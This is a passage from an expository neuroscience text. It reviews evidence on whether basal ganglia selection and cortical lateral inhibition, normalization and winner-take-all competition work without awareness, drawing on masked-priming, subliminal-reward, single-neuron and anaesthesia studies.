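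The evidence is weaker for memory gates than for movement gates. Arcizet and Krauzlis's recordings are compatible with memory gates but were not a test of them. By analogy with the rats that could not stop biting, a person whose memory gates were stuck open should lose the digit as soon as the next letter arrived, and a person whose gates were stuck shut should be unable to store anything new. Surgery on the output nuclei has mild cognitive effects, which counts against a strong version of the model. But surgeons usually target the part of these nuclei that serves movement, so the channels to the prefrontal cortex may be left intact.

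## Do the basal ganglia work without awareness?

If the basal ganglia can choose between two competing responses when a person cannot report the stimulus that triggered the competition, their selection does not depend on conscious access to that stimulus. Unawareness of the neurons themselves proves little. Someone reaching for a cup is normally aware of the cup and the reach but not of the basal ganglia output neurons that stop firing in between, and nobody is aware of neurons firing in the workspace either.

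Rats and monkeys cannot report what they noticed, so the best evidence comes from people. Researchers have hidden arrows and reward cues behind other images, recorded single neurons while patients tried to detect very faint touches, and given volunteers a drug that acts on dopamine receptors. Neurologists have also described people with damaged basal ganglia who remain aware of their surroundings but rarely start anything on their own.

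### The hidden arrow

In 1998 the psychologists Martin Eimer and Friederike Schlaghecken published a task in which an unseen arrow changes how fast people respond to a visible one. Participants press a left or right button to match the direction of the visible arrow, called the target. Shortly before the target, another arrow, the prime, appears for about 20 milliseconds. A pattern called a mask then replaces the prime and keeps people from seeing it. A prime is compatible if it points the same way as the target and incompatible if it points the other way.

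When the target follows almost immediately, a compatible prime speeds up the response, as expected if the prime had already begun to prepare it. But when the target comes 100 to 200 milliseconds later, a compatible prime slows the response. Researchers call this reversal the negative compatibility effect.

Sumner (2008), in *Negative and positive masked-priming*, sets out the original explanation. If the prime points left, it partly activates the left-hand response, which partly suppresses the right-hand response through lateral inhibition. The mask then removes the evidence for a left-pointing arrow, and the brain inhibits the half-prepared left-hand response before it becomes a movement. This also frees the right-hand response from suppression. If a left-pointing target appears at this moment, it requires the response that the brain has just suppressed.

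Scalp recordings fit this sequence. By comparing activity over the motor cortex on the two sides of the head, researchers can tell which hand the brain is preparing to move. Ocampo and Finkbeiner (2013), in *The negative compatibility effect with relevant masks*, describe recordings by Eimer and Schlaghecken in which preparation favoured the prime's hand after about 200 milliseconds and the other hand after about 350. Seiss, Klippel and colleagues (2014), in *The Relationship between Reversed Masked Priming and the Tri-Phasic Pattern*, found both phases even on trials without a target. The prime and mask are therefore enough to make preparation favour one response and then the other.

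Sumner, Nachev and colleagues (2007), in *Human Medial Frontal Cortex Mediates Unconscious Inhibition of Voluntary Action*, used the task to find out which parts of the brain this inhibition needs. Each prime lasted 20 milliseconds, and the target came 150 milliseconds after the prime. When asked which way the prime pointed, participants were right 52 per cent of the time on average, and nobody scored above chance. All of them said they had not seen the primes. Yet all nine healthy participants pressed the button more slowly after compatible primes, by 9 to 43 milliseconds, with an average of 22.

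The researchers then tested two patients with unusually small injuries on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. One, CB, had damage to the supplementary motor area, which helps control the hands, and to the supplementary eye field, which helps control the eyes. Compatible primes sped up his hand responses by 54 milliseconds and his eye movements by 14. The other, JR, had lost about a third of a cubic centimetre of tissue, mainly in the eye field. Compatible primes slowed his hand responses by 34 milliseconds, which is the normal reversal, but sped up his eye movements by 16. A third patient had a much larger injury just in front of these areas, but her hand and eye responses were normal.

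In CB and JR, the unseen arrow still activated a response, but nothing suppressed it afterwards. The inhibition was apparently missing rather than late, because CB's hand responses showed no sign of it even when the target came half a second after the prime. Two patients is a very small sample, but JR's normal hand responses make it hard to blame the result on poor vision or a general problem with the task.

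### Where the basal ganglia come in

These injuries were in the cortex, so they do not show that the basal ganglia take part. Evidence that they do comes from Huntington's disease, which destroys cells in the striatum. Aron, Schlaghecken and colleagues (2003), in *Inhibition of subliminally primed responses is mediated by the caudate and thalamus*, gave the masked-arrow task to patients in the early stages of the disease. About a third of them had chorea (involuntary jerking movements) and showed no reversal. The others had little or no chorea, and their reversal was larger than normal.

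The circuit could explain this split, because some striatal cells release actions and others help suppress them. Aron and colleagues draw on a theory that chorea results from losing the cells that help suppress actions. Patients without those cells would have trouble stopping a movement that an unseen arrow had started. In the other patients, the disease may also have destroyed cells that release actions, which would leave them with too much inhibition.

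This fits well, but the study was small. D'Ostilio and Garraux (2012) report in *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* that it had 15 patients, whose reversal as a group was as large as that of healthy people. The case for a striatal role therefore depends on dividing the patients by their symptoms, and on an explanation that allows for both too little inhibition and too much.

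Aron and colleagues also scanned healthy volunteers. Activity in the caudate nucleus and thalamus changed with the inhibition of the primed response, but not reliably with its initial activation or with the conflict between prime and target. D'Ostilio, Collette and colleagues later scanned 26 people at five delays between mask and target (*Evidence for a Role of a Cortico-Subcortical Network*, 2012). Compatible primes sped up responses by 21 milliseconds at the shortest delay and slowed them by 12 milliseconds at delays of 100 and 150 milliseconds. The striatum and supplementary motor area were more active at the delays that produced the reversal.

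Aron and colleagues had instead found less activity in the striatum during inhibition. D'Ostilio and colleagues suggest that different statistical methods may explain the disagreement. Both experiments link the striatum to the reversal, but if the direction of the result depends on the analysis, it can't show what the striatum was doing.

Results from Parkinson's disease are also mixed. Some studies found a weaker, more variable or delayed reversal, but one that tested a wider range of delays found no difference from healthy people. *Impaired automatic but intact volitional inhibition in primary tic disorders* reports that this automatic inhibition was impaired in people with tics, who could still stop a movement deliberately. Sumner and colleagues suspect that the basal ganglia receive the inhibition rather than produce it, and that the medial frontal cortex influences them through the loops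 that connect the two. If so, the basal ganglia take part in the competition between responses, but its outcome depends heavily on the cortex.

### Could the mask be responsible?

All this assumes that the reversal comes from inhibiting a movement, but some researchers have argued that it comes from the mask. In many early experiments, the mask consisted of left- and right-pointing arrows laid on top of each other. After a left-pointing prime, the only new element in such a mask is the right-pointing arrow, which could prime the right hand in the ordinary way. The second priming would then produce the reversal without any inhibition of the first response.

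Sumner's review accepts that this happens with masks made of overlapping arrows. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the reversal also occurs with masks of chequerboards or of horizontal and vertical lines, which share no shapes with the arrows. When researchers put more lines of one direction into a random mask, the effect was much smaller than the usual reversal. Sumner and colleagues had used random lines with their patients for this reason.

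Ocampo and Finkbeiner compared the two explanations by having people reach to touch the left or right side instead of pressing a button. If the mask primes the opposite response, the hand should first move the wrong way after a compatible prime. If the brain has only inhibited the correct response, the hand should move the correct way but more slowly. They used a mask with arrow-like lines, which should have favoured the mask explanation, but their results pointed to inhibition.

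It remains unclear what triggers the inhibition. The half-prepared response may set it off, or the sudden appearance of the mask may act as an emergency brake. Sumner notes that in several experiments, a reversal occurred only when another stimulus appeared between the prime and the target. It occurred even when this stimulus did not overlap the prime and people could see both.

The reversal does not require the prime to be invisible. In one experiment that Sumner describes, Schlaghecken and two colleagues trained people until they could identify a faint prime as accurately as a stronger one. The faint prime still slowed compatible responses. In this experiment, the competition between left-hand and right-hand responses was much the same whether or not people could identify the arrow that started it, which is good evidence that awareness of the arrow plays no part.

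This also makes it less important that tests of visibility are imperfect. Schlaghecken, Rowley and colleagues (2008), in *The negative compatibility effect*, found that people's scores at guessing a prime's direction depend on their previous experience with it, and that the prime can influence the guess by directly activating a hand. Someone may therefore score above chance without seeing the prime.

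### Learning from hidden rewards

The masked-arrow task relies on a link between arrows and hands that people already have. The basal ganglia also seem to learn from rewards which response to favour, and this learning might also work without awareness. *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues, 2008) tested this with a gambling game. On each trial, an abstract symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two masks. The participant then chose between a safe response, which neither won nor lost money, and a risky one. Depending on the hidden symbol, the risky response won a pound, lost a pound or had no effect. Participants could see the outcome but not the symbol, and the researchers told them to follow their intuition.

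The researchers described the learning with a standard rule:

V_new = V_old + α × (r − V_old)

V is the value of a symbol, r is the outcome, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. Suppose a symbol has a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. Winning a pound raises the value to 0.6, while losing a pound lowers it to 0.2. The learner needs only a running value for each symbol, not knowledge of the game's rules.

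By the end, the 20 participants chose correctly about 63 per cent of the time and won £7.50 on average, whereas guessing would have won nothing. When the researchers finally showed them the symbols, the participants preferred the ones that had brought money but said they had never seen them. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the values and prediction errors calculated from the rule. On a separate test of whether two masked symbols were the same or different, the participants scored 48 per cent, where chance is 50.

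That test may have been too hard for occasional glimpses of the symbols to raise scores noticeably. Suppose that people glimpse one symbol in six. To compare two symbols they usually need to see both, which would happen on only about one trial in 36 and would raise their score to just over 51 per cent. In the gambling game, one glimpse is enough. Someone who learned from these glimpses and guessed the rest of the time could choose correctly on up to 58 per cent of trials, which is within the reported margin of error of about five percentage points around 63. Chance performance on the test therefore cannot rule out that people saw some of the symbols, although this calculation does not show that they did.

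Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, used a more direct test. Their cues were masked arrows that predicted winning or losing money, and participants later had to say which way single masked arrows pointed. The researchers excluded four people who could do this. The other 21 accepted the gamble on about 65 per cent of trials with the winning arrow and 40 per cent with the losing one. In a further experiment, an oval appeared on the opposite side of the screen just before each arrow to draw attention away from it, and the 22 people analysed showed no learning.

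Mastropasqua and Turatto conclude that this kind of learning needs attention but not awareness. They acknowledge that the mask may instead have hidden the arrow more completely when people were attending elsewhere. They think this unlikely because attention does not seem to change how well a mask works at such short intervals between arrow and mask. Excluding people who score well on a visibility test is also unreliable, because scores vary by chance and some people who could see a little will do badly and stay in the analysis.

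Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, avoided this by checking awareness on every trial. After each gamble, participants said whether the hidden symbol was symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in their answer. The researchers counted a trial as aware if the participant was correct and had any confidence. They removed these trials, about 17 per cent of trials, along with nine people who had too many of them.

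The remaining 27 people showed no reliable learning. Their sensitivity to the difference between winning and losing symbols was 0.07, on a scale where zero means none. The researchers had expected about 0.7, based on the results of Pessiglione and colleagues, and their analysis favoured no learning over an effect of that size by nearly four to one. Heart rate gave a similar result. It slowed more after a loss than after a win on aware trials, which is a normal reaction to a mistake, but slowed equally after both on unaware trials. The group's 2021 experiments had also found no learning under strict control of awareness.

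Inattention probably does not explain the failure, since participants had to judge the hidden symbol's shape on every trial. But they did not clearly learn on the aware trials either, perhaps because there were too few, so the experiment does not clearly show that its method could detect learning. The gap of about two seconds between the symbol and the outcome may also have hindered learning, although Skora and colleagues say their earlier experiments failed with shorter gaps too. A weak effect remains possible. Skora and colleagues' own criterion would have made the result inconclusive if they had expected a sensitivity of 0.45, as Mastropasqua and Turatto found, even though 0.07 is far below that.

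So it is doubtful that people can learn the value of a cue they never see, and any such learning is probably weak. The brain scans are also harder to interpret, because striatal activity that follows the value of a hidden symbol is evidence of unconscious learning only if people really didn't see the symbol. People may, however, be aware of a cue and its outcome without being able to say what they have learned about them. In an earlier version of the gambling game with visible symbols, some people worked out the rules, while others improved by what they called intuition.

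Hidden rewards may still affect how hard people try. D'Ostilio and Garraux describe another experiment by Pessiglione's group, in which people squeezed a grip for money. They squeezed harder for a larger sum even when they could not report how much was at stake, and the effect involved the ventral pallidum, another part of the basal ganglia. The task doesn't require people to learn what a new symbol means, because they already know what money is worth.

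### Touches that people feel or miss

In the experiments with arrows and rewards, researchers tried to keep stimuli out of awareness and looked for effects on behaviour. Another question is whether the basal ganglia help determine what enters awareness. Pereira, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings*, studied patients with Parkinson's disease or tremor who were awake during operations to implant electrodes. A device on the patient's palm vibrated for a tenth of a second, so faintly that the patient felt it only about half the time. After a delay, a sound cued the patient to say aloud whether there had been a vibration. The delay let the researchers record responses to the touch before the patient replied, and the spoken answer meant the patient didn't have to move a hand.

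The researchers recorded neurons in the subthalamic nucleus and the thalamus. Of the 35 neurons with good enough data, eight (23 per cent) fired at different rates depending on whether the patient detected the touch. Each came from a different patient. The difference began about 160 milliseconds after the touch on average and lasted about 100 milliseconds. Six of the eight fired more when the patient missed the touch.

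Pereira and colleagues suggest that the subthalamic nucleus helps to gate awareness of touch. In their view, evidence of a touch builds up in the cortex, and the person feels the touch when the evidence crosses a threshold. The subthalamic nucleus inhibits the cortex through the rest of the circuit, so higher activity in the nucleus could raise the threshold and make a faint touch go unnoticed. The nucleus would then affect conscious access to the touch without representing the touch itself. This resembles the permission signal for movement and the finding by Ging-Jehli and colleagues that stronger subthalamic rhythms can give people more time to decide between conflicting responses.

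However, a threshold for feeling a touch is hard to distinguish from a threshold for reporting it. A patient might feel the same slight tingle on two trials but answer "no" on one because they are more cautious. Subthalamic activity could reflect this caution rather than any change in experience. Patients clearly had to make such judgements, because they reported a vibration on about a quarter of the trials that had none. Asking how sure they were might have helped to separate the two thresholds. The researchers did ask, but most patients had just woken from anaesthesia and used only one of the two possible answers, so their confidence could not be analysed.

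The experiment also does not test whether the neurons carry content. Such a test would need at least two different sensations, such as touches on two fingers, but every touch was a similar vibration on the palm. The neurons did not reliably respond to differences in vibration strength, which is consistent with their acting as a gate, but the strengths varied little.

The timing also has more than one possible explanation. Stockart and colleagues point out that attention, arousal and expectation can differ between trials where people notice a stimulus and trials where they miss it. A neuron's activity may therefore reflect something that makes noticing more likely, or something that follows from noticing, rather than awareness itself. If the subthalamic nucleus works as a gate, its activity is one of the conditions for awareness.

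There were also very few relevant cells. The thalamus is not part of the basal ganglia, and the reported percentages imply that only four of the eight neurons were in the subthalamic nucleus. Pereira and colleagues have shown that activity there can differ with what a person reports feeling, but it is not yet known whether that activity changes what the person feels.

### A drug that made no difference

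Researchers can test whether the basal ganglia influence awareness by changing how they work. Earlier studies had linked dopamine in the striatum with noticing stimuli. For example, people with more D2 dopamine receptors available in the striatum had a larger attentional blink. In *Conscious perception and the modulatory role of dopamine* (2020), Boonstra, van Schouwenburg and colleagues therefore gave volunteers cabergoline, which activates D2 receptors, on one day and a placebo on another. Their final sample was 25 people.

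The volunteers judged digits hidden by a mask, did an attentional blink task and told faces from houses. The usual effects all appeared, including the blink, and people identified the digits better when the mask came later. Cabergoline did not reliably change any of this, nor did it change the brain's electrical responses to the masked digits. The statistical evidence that the drug had no effect was strong for masking but weaker for the attentional blink.

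The result does not rule out that the basal ganglia affect awareness. At low doses cabergoline may mainly reduce bursts of dopamine, so its overall effect on the striatum is hard to predict. The volunteers' blood pressure fell and they felt less calm, but their blink rate, a rough guide to dopamine in the striatum, did not change. Also, 85 per cent of them correctly guessed which day they had taken the drug. The result counts against the idea that any substantial change at D2 receptors alters what people notice, but a gate that depends on the subthalamic nucleus could still exist.

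### Awake but doing nothing

In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients who had almost stopped doing anything of their own accord. They had damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, often in the globus pallidus. They were awake and not paralysed, but could spend hours doing nothing if nobody disturbed them. When asked what they had been thinking about, some said their minds had been empty. Yet they answered questions sensibly and carried out tasks when prompted, and some did well on intelligence tests. Neurologists call this condition loss of psychic self-activation, or auto-activation deficit.

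These patients had conscious access in the functional sense, at least when another person prompted them. They could take in a question, reason about it and report an answer. This required holding new information in mind, so any gates on working memory that the basal ganglia control must still have worked to some extent. But the patients could not get started on their own. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* lists starting an intentional action unprompted among the things that require consciousness, and the deficit in Laplane's patients suggests that consciousness alone is not enough for it.

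Part of the problem may be that rewards no longer move such patients to act. D'Ostilio and Garraux cite a study by Schmidt and colleagues of people with damage to the striatum and pallidum on both sides of the brain, who did not adjust their movements to the value of a reward. In terms of the selection models, these patients may recognise that something is worth having without this making any action more salient. An instruction from someone else could provide the missing salience.

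The circuit does not easily explain why the patients are inactive. The internal globus pallidus holds actions back, so damage to it should release them, as silencing the substantia nigra did in the rats that could not stop biting. Perhaps the inactivity comes from damage to other parts of the pallidum or to the striatum, since these injuries are rarely confined to one structure. It may also be that starting an action requires a well-timed release, which a permanent loss of inhibition cannot provide.

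The reports of an empty mind are the most interesting part for a theory of access, and the least certain. If they are accurate, the basal ganglia help bring thoughts to mind without an outside prompt. But a person who rarely starts anything may also make little effort to remember or describe a passing thought.

### Selecting, influencing and gaining access

The masked-arrow experiments are good evidence that the brain can resolve competition between two responses without awareness of what started it. The basal ganglia probably take part, given the results from Huntington's disease and brain scans, but the injuries of CB and JR show that the medial frontal cortex is needed too. The competition also depends on a conscious task. Participants had agreed to press buttons in response to arrows, and a hidden arrow might have much less effect without that instruction. There is little reason to think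 that people can also learn the value of hidden cues.

The evidence that the basal ganglia influence awareness is weaker. For faint stimuli, it consists mainly of correlations, including some from a handful of subthalamic neurons, and the one attempt to change perception with a dopamine drug failed. Evidence from Laplane's patients suggests that the basal ganglia influence which thoughts arise without a prompt. They could do this even if they had no effect on whether a person feels a faint touch.

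Neither possibility would make selection by the basal ganglia the same thing as conscious access, and the masked-arrow experiments count against equating the two. A hidden arrow can activate a hand response, which the brain can then suppress, while the person remains unable to say which way the arrow pointed. The inhibition is also narrow, as Sumner and colleagues note that hidden stimuli associated with foot movements do not inhibit hand responses. The arrow's direction thus affects one kind of movement without becoming available for report or other uses. Any theory that places consciousness in subcortical selection itself has to explain why the person cannot report the arrow's direction even though it influenced this selection.

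## Lateral inhibition in the eye and the cortex

Lateral inhibition can suppress a competing hand movement, as in the masked-arrow experiments, but it also acts on sensory signals from the earliest stages of vision. Physiologists first measured it precisely in the horseshoe crab, whose eye is simple enough that a short equation can describe how its cells inhibit one another.

### Sharpening an edge

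Each facet of the crab's large side eyes has its own cluster of light-sensitive cells and its own nerve fibre to the brain. The physiologist Haldan Keffer Hartline learned to split the optic nerve until only one active fibre remained, so he could count its impulses. Hartline (1967), in *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, recalls that stray light in the laboratory often made a fibre fire more slowly. The light was falling mainly on neighbouring facets, which were inhibiting the one he was studying. Cutting the fibres that run sideways between the facets stopped the effect.

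Hartline then recorded from two facets at once. When he lit each one alone, they fired 53 and 46 impulses in a second and a half. When he lit both, they fired 43 and 35. Each had lost between 0.25 and 0.3 impulses for every impulse the other fired. The loss depended on how fast the neighbour was firing rather than on how much light reached it, so each cell's output also affected the inhibition that came back to it. Hartline and his colleague Floyd Ratliff described this with one equation per cell:

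r_p = e_p − Σ K_pj × (r_j − r⁰_pj)

Here e_p is the rate at which cell p would fire without inhibition, and r_p is its actual firing rate. K_pj is how strongly neighbour j inhibits p, and r⁰_pj is the threshold firing rate above which j begins to inhibit p. The sum covers every neighbour firing above its threshold. Distant neighbours generally have a smaller K and a higher threshold.

A simplified example shows the effect at an edge. Suppose six cells in a row receive inputs of 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20, and each loses a tenth of each immediate neighbour's input. The second cell loses 1 on each side and gives 8. The third loses 1 to its dim neighbour and 2 to its bright one, and gives 7. Similarly, the fourth gives 17 and the fifth 16. Right next to the edge, the dim side is therefore dimmer and the bright side brighter than one cell further away. The difference between the two sides is still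 10 at the edge but falls to 8 away from it. The real equation uses the neighbours' outputs instead of their inputs. In a longer row, it gives about 8.4, 7.4, 17.6 and 16.6 for the same four positions around the edge, which is the same pattern.

Ratliff and Hartline found this pattern in the crab by slowly moving a boundary between light and dark across the eye's view. When they covered every facet except one, that facet's firing rate followed the light level. When they uncovered the rest, the rate dipped on the dark side of the boundary and peaked on the bright side. People looking at a similar boundary see a dark stripe and a bright stripe in the same places. These stripes are called Mach bands, after the physicist Ernst Mach, who attributed them to inhibition a century before Hartline's lecture.

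Inhibition also sharpens changes over time. It takes a moment to build up, so the first burst of firing after a sudden light is at full strength, and then the rate drops.

The cells in the crab's eye compete only in the sense that each one lowers its neighbours' output. All the cells in the example keep firing, so none of them wins, and the optic nerve still carries what Hartline calls "not too grossly distorted representations" of the light and shade in view.

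### Suppression in the visual cortex

According to Maass (2000), *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, inhibitory neurons make up no more than 15 per cent of the neurons in the cortex and usually connect only to nearby cells. Most belong to three groups, named after molecules the cells contain. Parvalbumin cells inhibit other neurons at or near the cell body, where they can quickly stop those neurons from firing. Somatostatin cells act on the dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's input. VIP cells mainly inhibit somatostatin cells, so their firing frees nearby excitatory neurons from some inhibition. This is the same two-step disinhibition as in the basal ganglia, on a much smaller scale.

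The effects of neighbouring neurons are easy to see in V1, the first cortical area to process visual signals. A neuron there responds to a small part of the scene, its receptive field, and usually responds most strongly to lines of a particular orientation. As an experimenter enlarges a patch of stripes shown to the neuron, its response first grows. In many neurons, the response then falls as the patch spreads into the surrounding region, an effect called surround suppression. *Locomotion Controls Spatial Integration in Mouse Visual Cortex* reports this effect in 60 of 89 neurons in awake mice, with no clear suppression in the other 29. A typical suppressed neuron responded about 30 per cent more strongly to the patch size that drove it best than to the largest patch.

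Similar features suppress one another most. In *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli*, Obeid and Miller (2025) sought to explain why suppression is strongest when the stripes in the surround have the same orientation as those in the centre. Using human brain scans, Fang, Bloem and colleagues (2023) found in *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3* that winding lines evoke stronger responses than straight parallel ones. They could explain this by assuming that neurons that prefer the same orientation inhibit each other most. A uniform texture would then evoke a weak response, and places where the orientation changes would stand out, much as edges do in the crab.

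A busy surround reduces both the excitation and the inhibition that the neuron receives, rather than adding inhibition. Obeid and Miller's model reproduces this finding too. The neuron must therefore fire less partly because the cells that excite it fire less. Sachdev, Krause and Mazer (2012), in *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices*, found general agreement that lateral inhibition contributes to surround suppression, but little direct evidence that inhibition within the cortex plays a major part. In the same year, Hillel Adesnik and colleagues reported that interfering with somatostatin cells weakened surround suppression in mice.

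Structures below the cortex also contribute to surround suppression, which probably has several causes. *Functional modulation of primary visual cortex by the superior colliculus* reports that inhibiting the upper layers of the colliculus in anaesthetised mice lowered an index of surround suppression in V1 from 0.39 to 0.32. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports that the suppression also differs between layers of V1 in its spatial scale, timing and the features that trigger it.

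### Dividing by the neighbours' activity

A single formula, divisive normalization, describes much of this suppression, whatever circuit produces it:

R_i = D_i^n / (σ^n + Σ D_j^n)

R_i is the response of neuron i, and D_i is its drive, the input it receives from the features it prefers. The sum includes the drives of a group of neurons, including i. The constant σ determines how much drive the neurons need before their responses level off, and an exponent n above 1 exaggerates the differences between their drives.

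If two neurons have drives of 10 and 5, with n = 2 and σ = 5, the denominator is 25 + 100 + 25 = 150, and the responses are 100/150 = 0.67 and 25/150 = 0.17. If each were driven alone, the stronger would respond at 0.80 and the weaker at 0.50. Driving both together therefore reduces the weaker neuron's response by two-thirds but the stronger's by only a sixth. A two-to-one ratio of drives becomes a four-to-one ratio of responses. The weaker neuron still responds, as any neuron with some drive always will under this formula.

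With small changes, the normalization formula also describes smell neurons in fruit flies and light receptors in turtles. Few people would say that the turtle's light receptors compete for conscious access, so normalization cannot be what makes a competition one for access.

### From graded suppression to a single winner

Graded suppression can turn into winner-take-all without any change in what is connected to what. Hartline and Ratliff's equation shows how. Suppose two cells with inputs of 10 and 9 inhibit each other equally, with no thresholds:

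| Strength of inhibition, K | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 |

As K increases, the small difference between the inputs produces a large difference between the outputs, until the cell with the weaker input stops firing. When K is above 1, only one cell keeps firing even if the inputs are identical. Whichever cell fires slightly more suppresses the other, which then inhibits it less, so the difference between them grows. The two crab cells had a K of less than 0.3, far below this threshold.

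Excitatory neurons in the cortex cannot inhibit each other directly, so Rutishauser, Douglas and Slotine (2011), in *Collective stability of networks of winner-take-all circuits*, analysed a more realistic circuit. Each excitatory unit excites itself with strength α. All of them excite one inhibitory unit, which inhibits them all equally. If two units with inputs I₁ and I₂ both stay active, the difference between their activities x₁ and x₂ settles at

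x₁ − x₂ = (I₁ − I₂) / (1 − α)

The shared inhibition is the same for both units, so it cancels out of this formula. With α at 0.5, the circuit doubles the difference between the inputs. With α at 0.9, it would multiply the difference by ten, although the weaker unit may fall silent first. Once α passes 1, only one of the two units stays active.

Whether this circuit becomes winner-take-all depends on α, the strength with which the units excite themselves. Inhibition has to be strong enough to stop the winner's activity from growing without limit. Rutishauser and colleagues prove that the circuit stays stable if α is less than 2√(β₁β₂) and β₁β₂ is less than 1, where β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of the connections from and to the inhibitory unit. With β₁ at 3 and β₂ at 0.3, for example, α can rise to about 1.89.

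Rutishauser and colleagues link two such circuits with excitatory connections, which can keep a winner active after its input has gone. A third circuit can then switch the pair to a new winner, depending on both the current winner and the next input. A pattern in the workspace model can also outlast the stimulus that started it. Since a handful of units can do the same, persistence alone is weak evidence of a workspace.

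To study what winner-take-all circuits can compute, Maass compared them with networks of threshold gates, which add up weighted inputs and switch on if the total is high enough. A one-way network needs at least n(n − 1)/2 + n gates to find the largest of n inputs, because each pair of inputs needs its own comparison. That is 55 gates for ten inputs and 5,050 for a hundred. Lateral inhibition can greatly reduce the number of components, and Maass cites an electronic chip that finds an approximate winner with only 2n transistors.

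A circuit that picks the largest input can also detect when exactly one of two lights is on, which no single threshold gate can do. Let s be the number of lights that are on, and let three units compete with inputs of 2, s + 1.5 and 2s. With no lights on, the inputs are 2, 1.5 and 0, and the first unit wins. With one light on, they are 2, 2.5 and 2, and the second wins. With both on, they are 2, 3.5 and 4, and the third wins. The second unit therefore wins only when exactly one light is on.

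Maass proves much more general results. A single gate that picks the k largest of suitable weighted sums can compute any yes-or-no function of yes-or-no inputs. A single soft winner-take-all gate, whose outputs reflect the ranking of its inputs, can be the only nonlinear part of a circuit that approximates any continuous function. All the weights can be positive, so the circuit needs inhibition only for the competition. The proofs show that a local competition with the right weights can carry out sophisticated computations without delivering its result to many different systems, but they do not show that the cortex works this way.

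### Competition under anaesthesia

Competition between cortical neurons probably does not need awareness if it persists under anaesthesia. Busse, Wade and Carandini (2009), in *Representation of Concurrent Stimuli by Population Activity in Visual Cortex*, tested this in anaesthetised cats, using a grid of 100 electrodes in V1. They showed the cats two overlaid sets of stripes at different orientations and compared the response with the responses to each set alone.

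When both sets had a contrast of 12 per cent, the combined response was close to the sum of the two separate responses, each multiplied by 0.77. When one set had a contrast of 50 per cent, its multiplier was 0.92 and the fainter set's was 0.02. The fainter stripes contributed almost nothing to the combined response, although they evoked a strong response when shown alone. A normalization model with only five adjustable parameters described the whole range, from nearly equal sharing to almost winner-take-all.

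Some of the competition may happen outside the cortex. *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex* argues that a model based on signals from the thalamus can explain much of Busse and colleagues' result without normalization by the surround. *Synapse-type-specific competitive Hebbian learning forms functional recurrent networks* also attributes most of this effect to the thalamus, but shows in a simulation that a cortical network can learn to produce it. The mechanism is therefore uncertain, but in either case the competition occurs in an anaesthetised animal.

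The overall pattern of suppression changes little between anaesthesia and wakefulness. Busse and colleagues found that the same model fitted scalp recordings from awake people, with nearly the same settings as for electrical signals from the cats' cortex. In *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023) found normalization in awake mice at strengths similar to those reported for cats and macaques. In the mouse colliculus experiments, the surround suppression index with the colliculus working normally was 0.39 under anaesthesia and 0.31 in awake mice.

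In *Inhibition dominates sensory responses in the awake cortex*, Haider, Häusser and Carandini (2012) measured excitation and inhibition in mouse V1. Under anaesthesia, inhibition matched excitation in strength and location. In awake mice, inhibition was much stronger than excitation and responded to stimuli across a far wider area. Haider and colleagues conclude that this strong, broad inhibition limits how far activity spreads and how long it lasts. If conscious access requires activity to spread widely, something other than weaker inhibition in V1 has to make that possible.

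An anaesthetised cat cannot report what it notices, so its lack of awareness is an assumption, though a reasonable one. If it holds, the cat results and the similar results in awake people suggest that local visual competition does not depend on awareness of the stimuli.

### Attention and biased competition

In 1995 the neuroscientists Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed biased competition, a theory of how such competitions affect what we attend to. Objects in view compete for a response from the same neurons. Some have an advantage because they are bright or appear suddenly, and others because they match what the person is looking for. The advantage for matching objects comes from signals sent back by later areas, including the prefrontal cortex. On this account, attention results from many biased competitions across the visual system and doesn't need a separate "spotlight" mechanism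 to select objects.

A 1985 experiment by Desimone and Jeffrey Moran shows the effect. They placed two stimuli within the receptive field of a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex, one that the neuron responded to strongly and one that it responded to weakly, if at all. When the monkey attended to the ineffective stimulus, the neuron's response to the effective one shrank, as if the receptive field had contracted around the attended place.

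Normalization can reproduce this if attention multiplies a neuron's drive before the division. In the earlier example, the weaker neuron had a drive of 5 and a response of 0.17. If attention triples its drive to 15, its response rises to 0.64 and the other neuron's falls from 0.67 to 0.29, so biasing one input reverses which neuron responds more strongly. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* supports this kind of model with evidence from people attending to objects.

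*Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex* describes the competing representations as "all vying for visual awareness". This description is reasonable if it means that a stronger response improves an object's chance of conscious access, but wrong if it means that each local contest decides access, because different contests can have different winners at the same time.

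*Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* reports that, in a part of the monkey brain that responds mainly to faces, some neurons responded to two objects almost as if only one were there, while in other conditions they averaged the two. A version of normalization explains both results. Suppose a neuron's neighbours respond ten times as strongly to a face as to a shoe. If the two objects have equal contrast and σ is negligible, the neuron's response to the pair is about 91 per cent of its response to the face plus 9 per cent of its response to the shoe. If the neighbours instead respond ten times as strongly to the shoe, the percentages swap. The face can therefore dominate the response in one region while the shoe dominates in another, and neither result shows which object the animal could act on or a person could report.

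A local loss may also be temporary. According to *Multiple objects evoke fluctuating responses in several regions of the visual pathway*, some neurons in monkeys switch between two stimuli as if responding to one at a time. In the motion area MT, they did this when the stimuli formed two distinct objects but not when they merged into one. If different neurons respond to different objects at a given moment, later areas could recover both.

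Winning a local competition is not enough for conscious access either. In Marti and colleagues' experiment, the letters that people missed still evoked normal early brain responses.

### Where a local result goes

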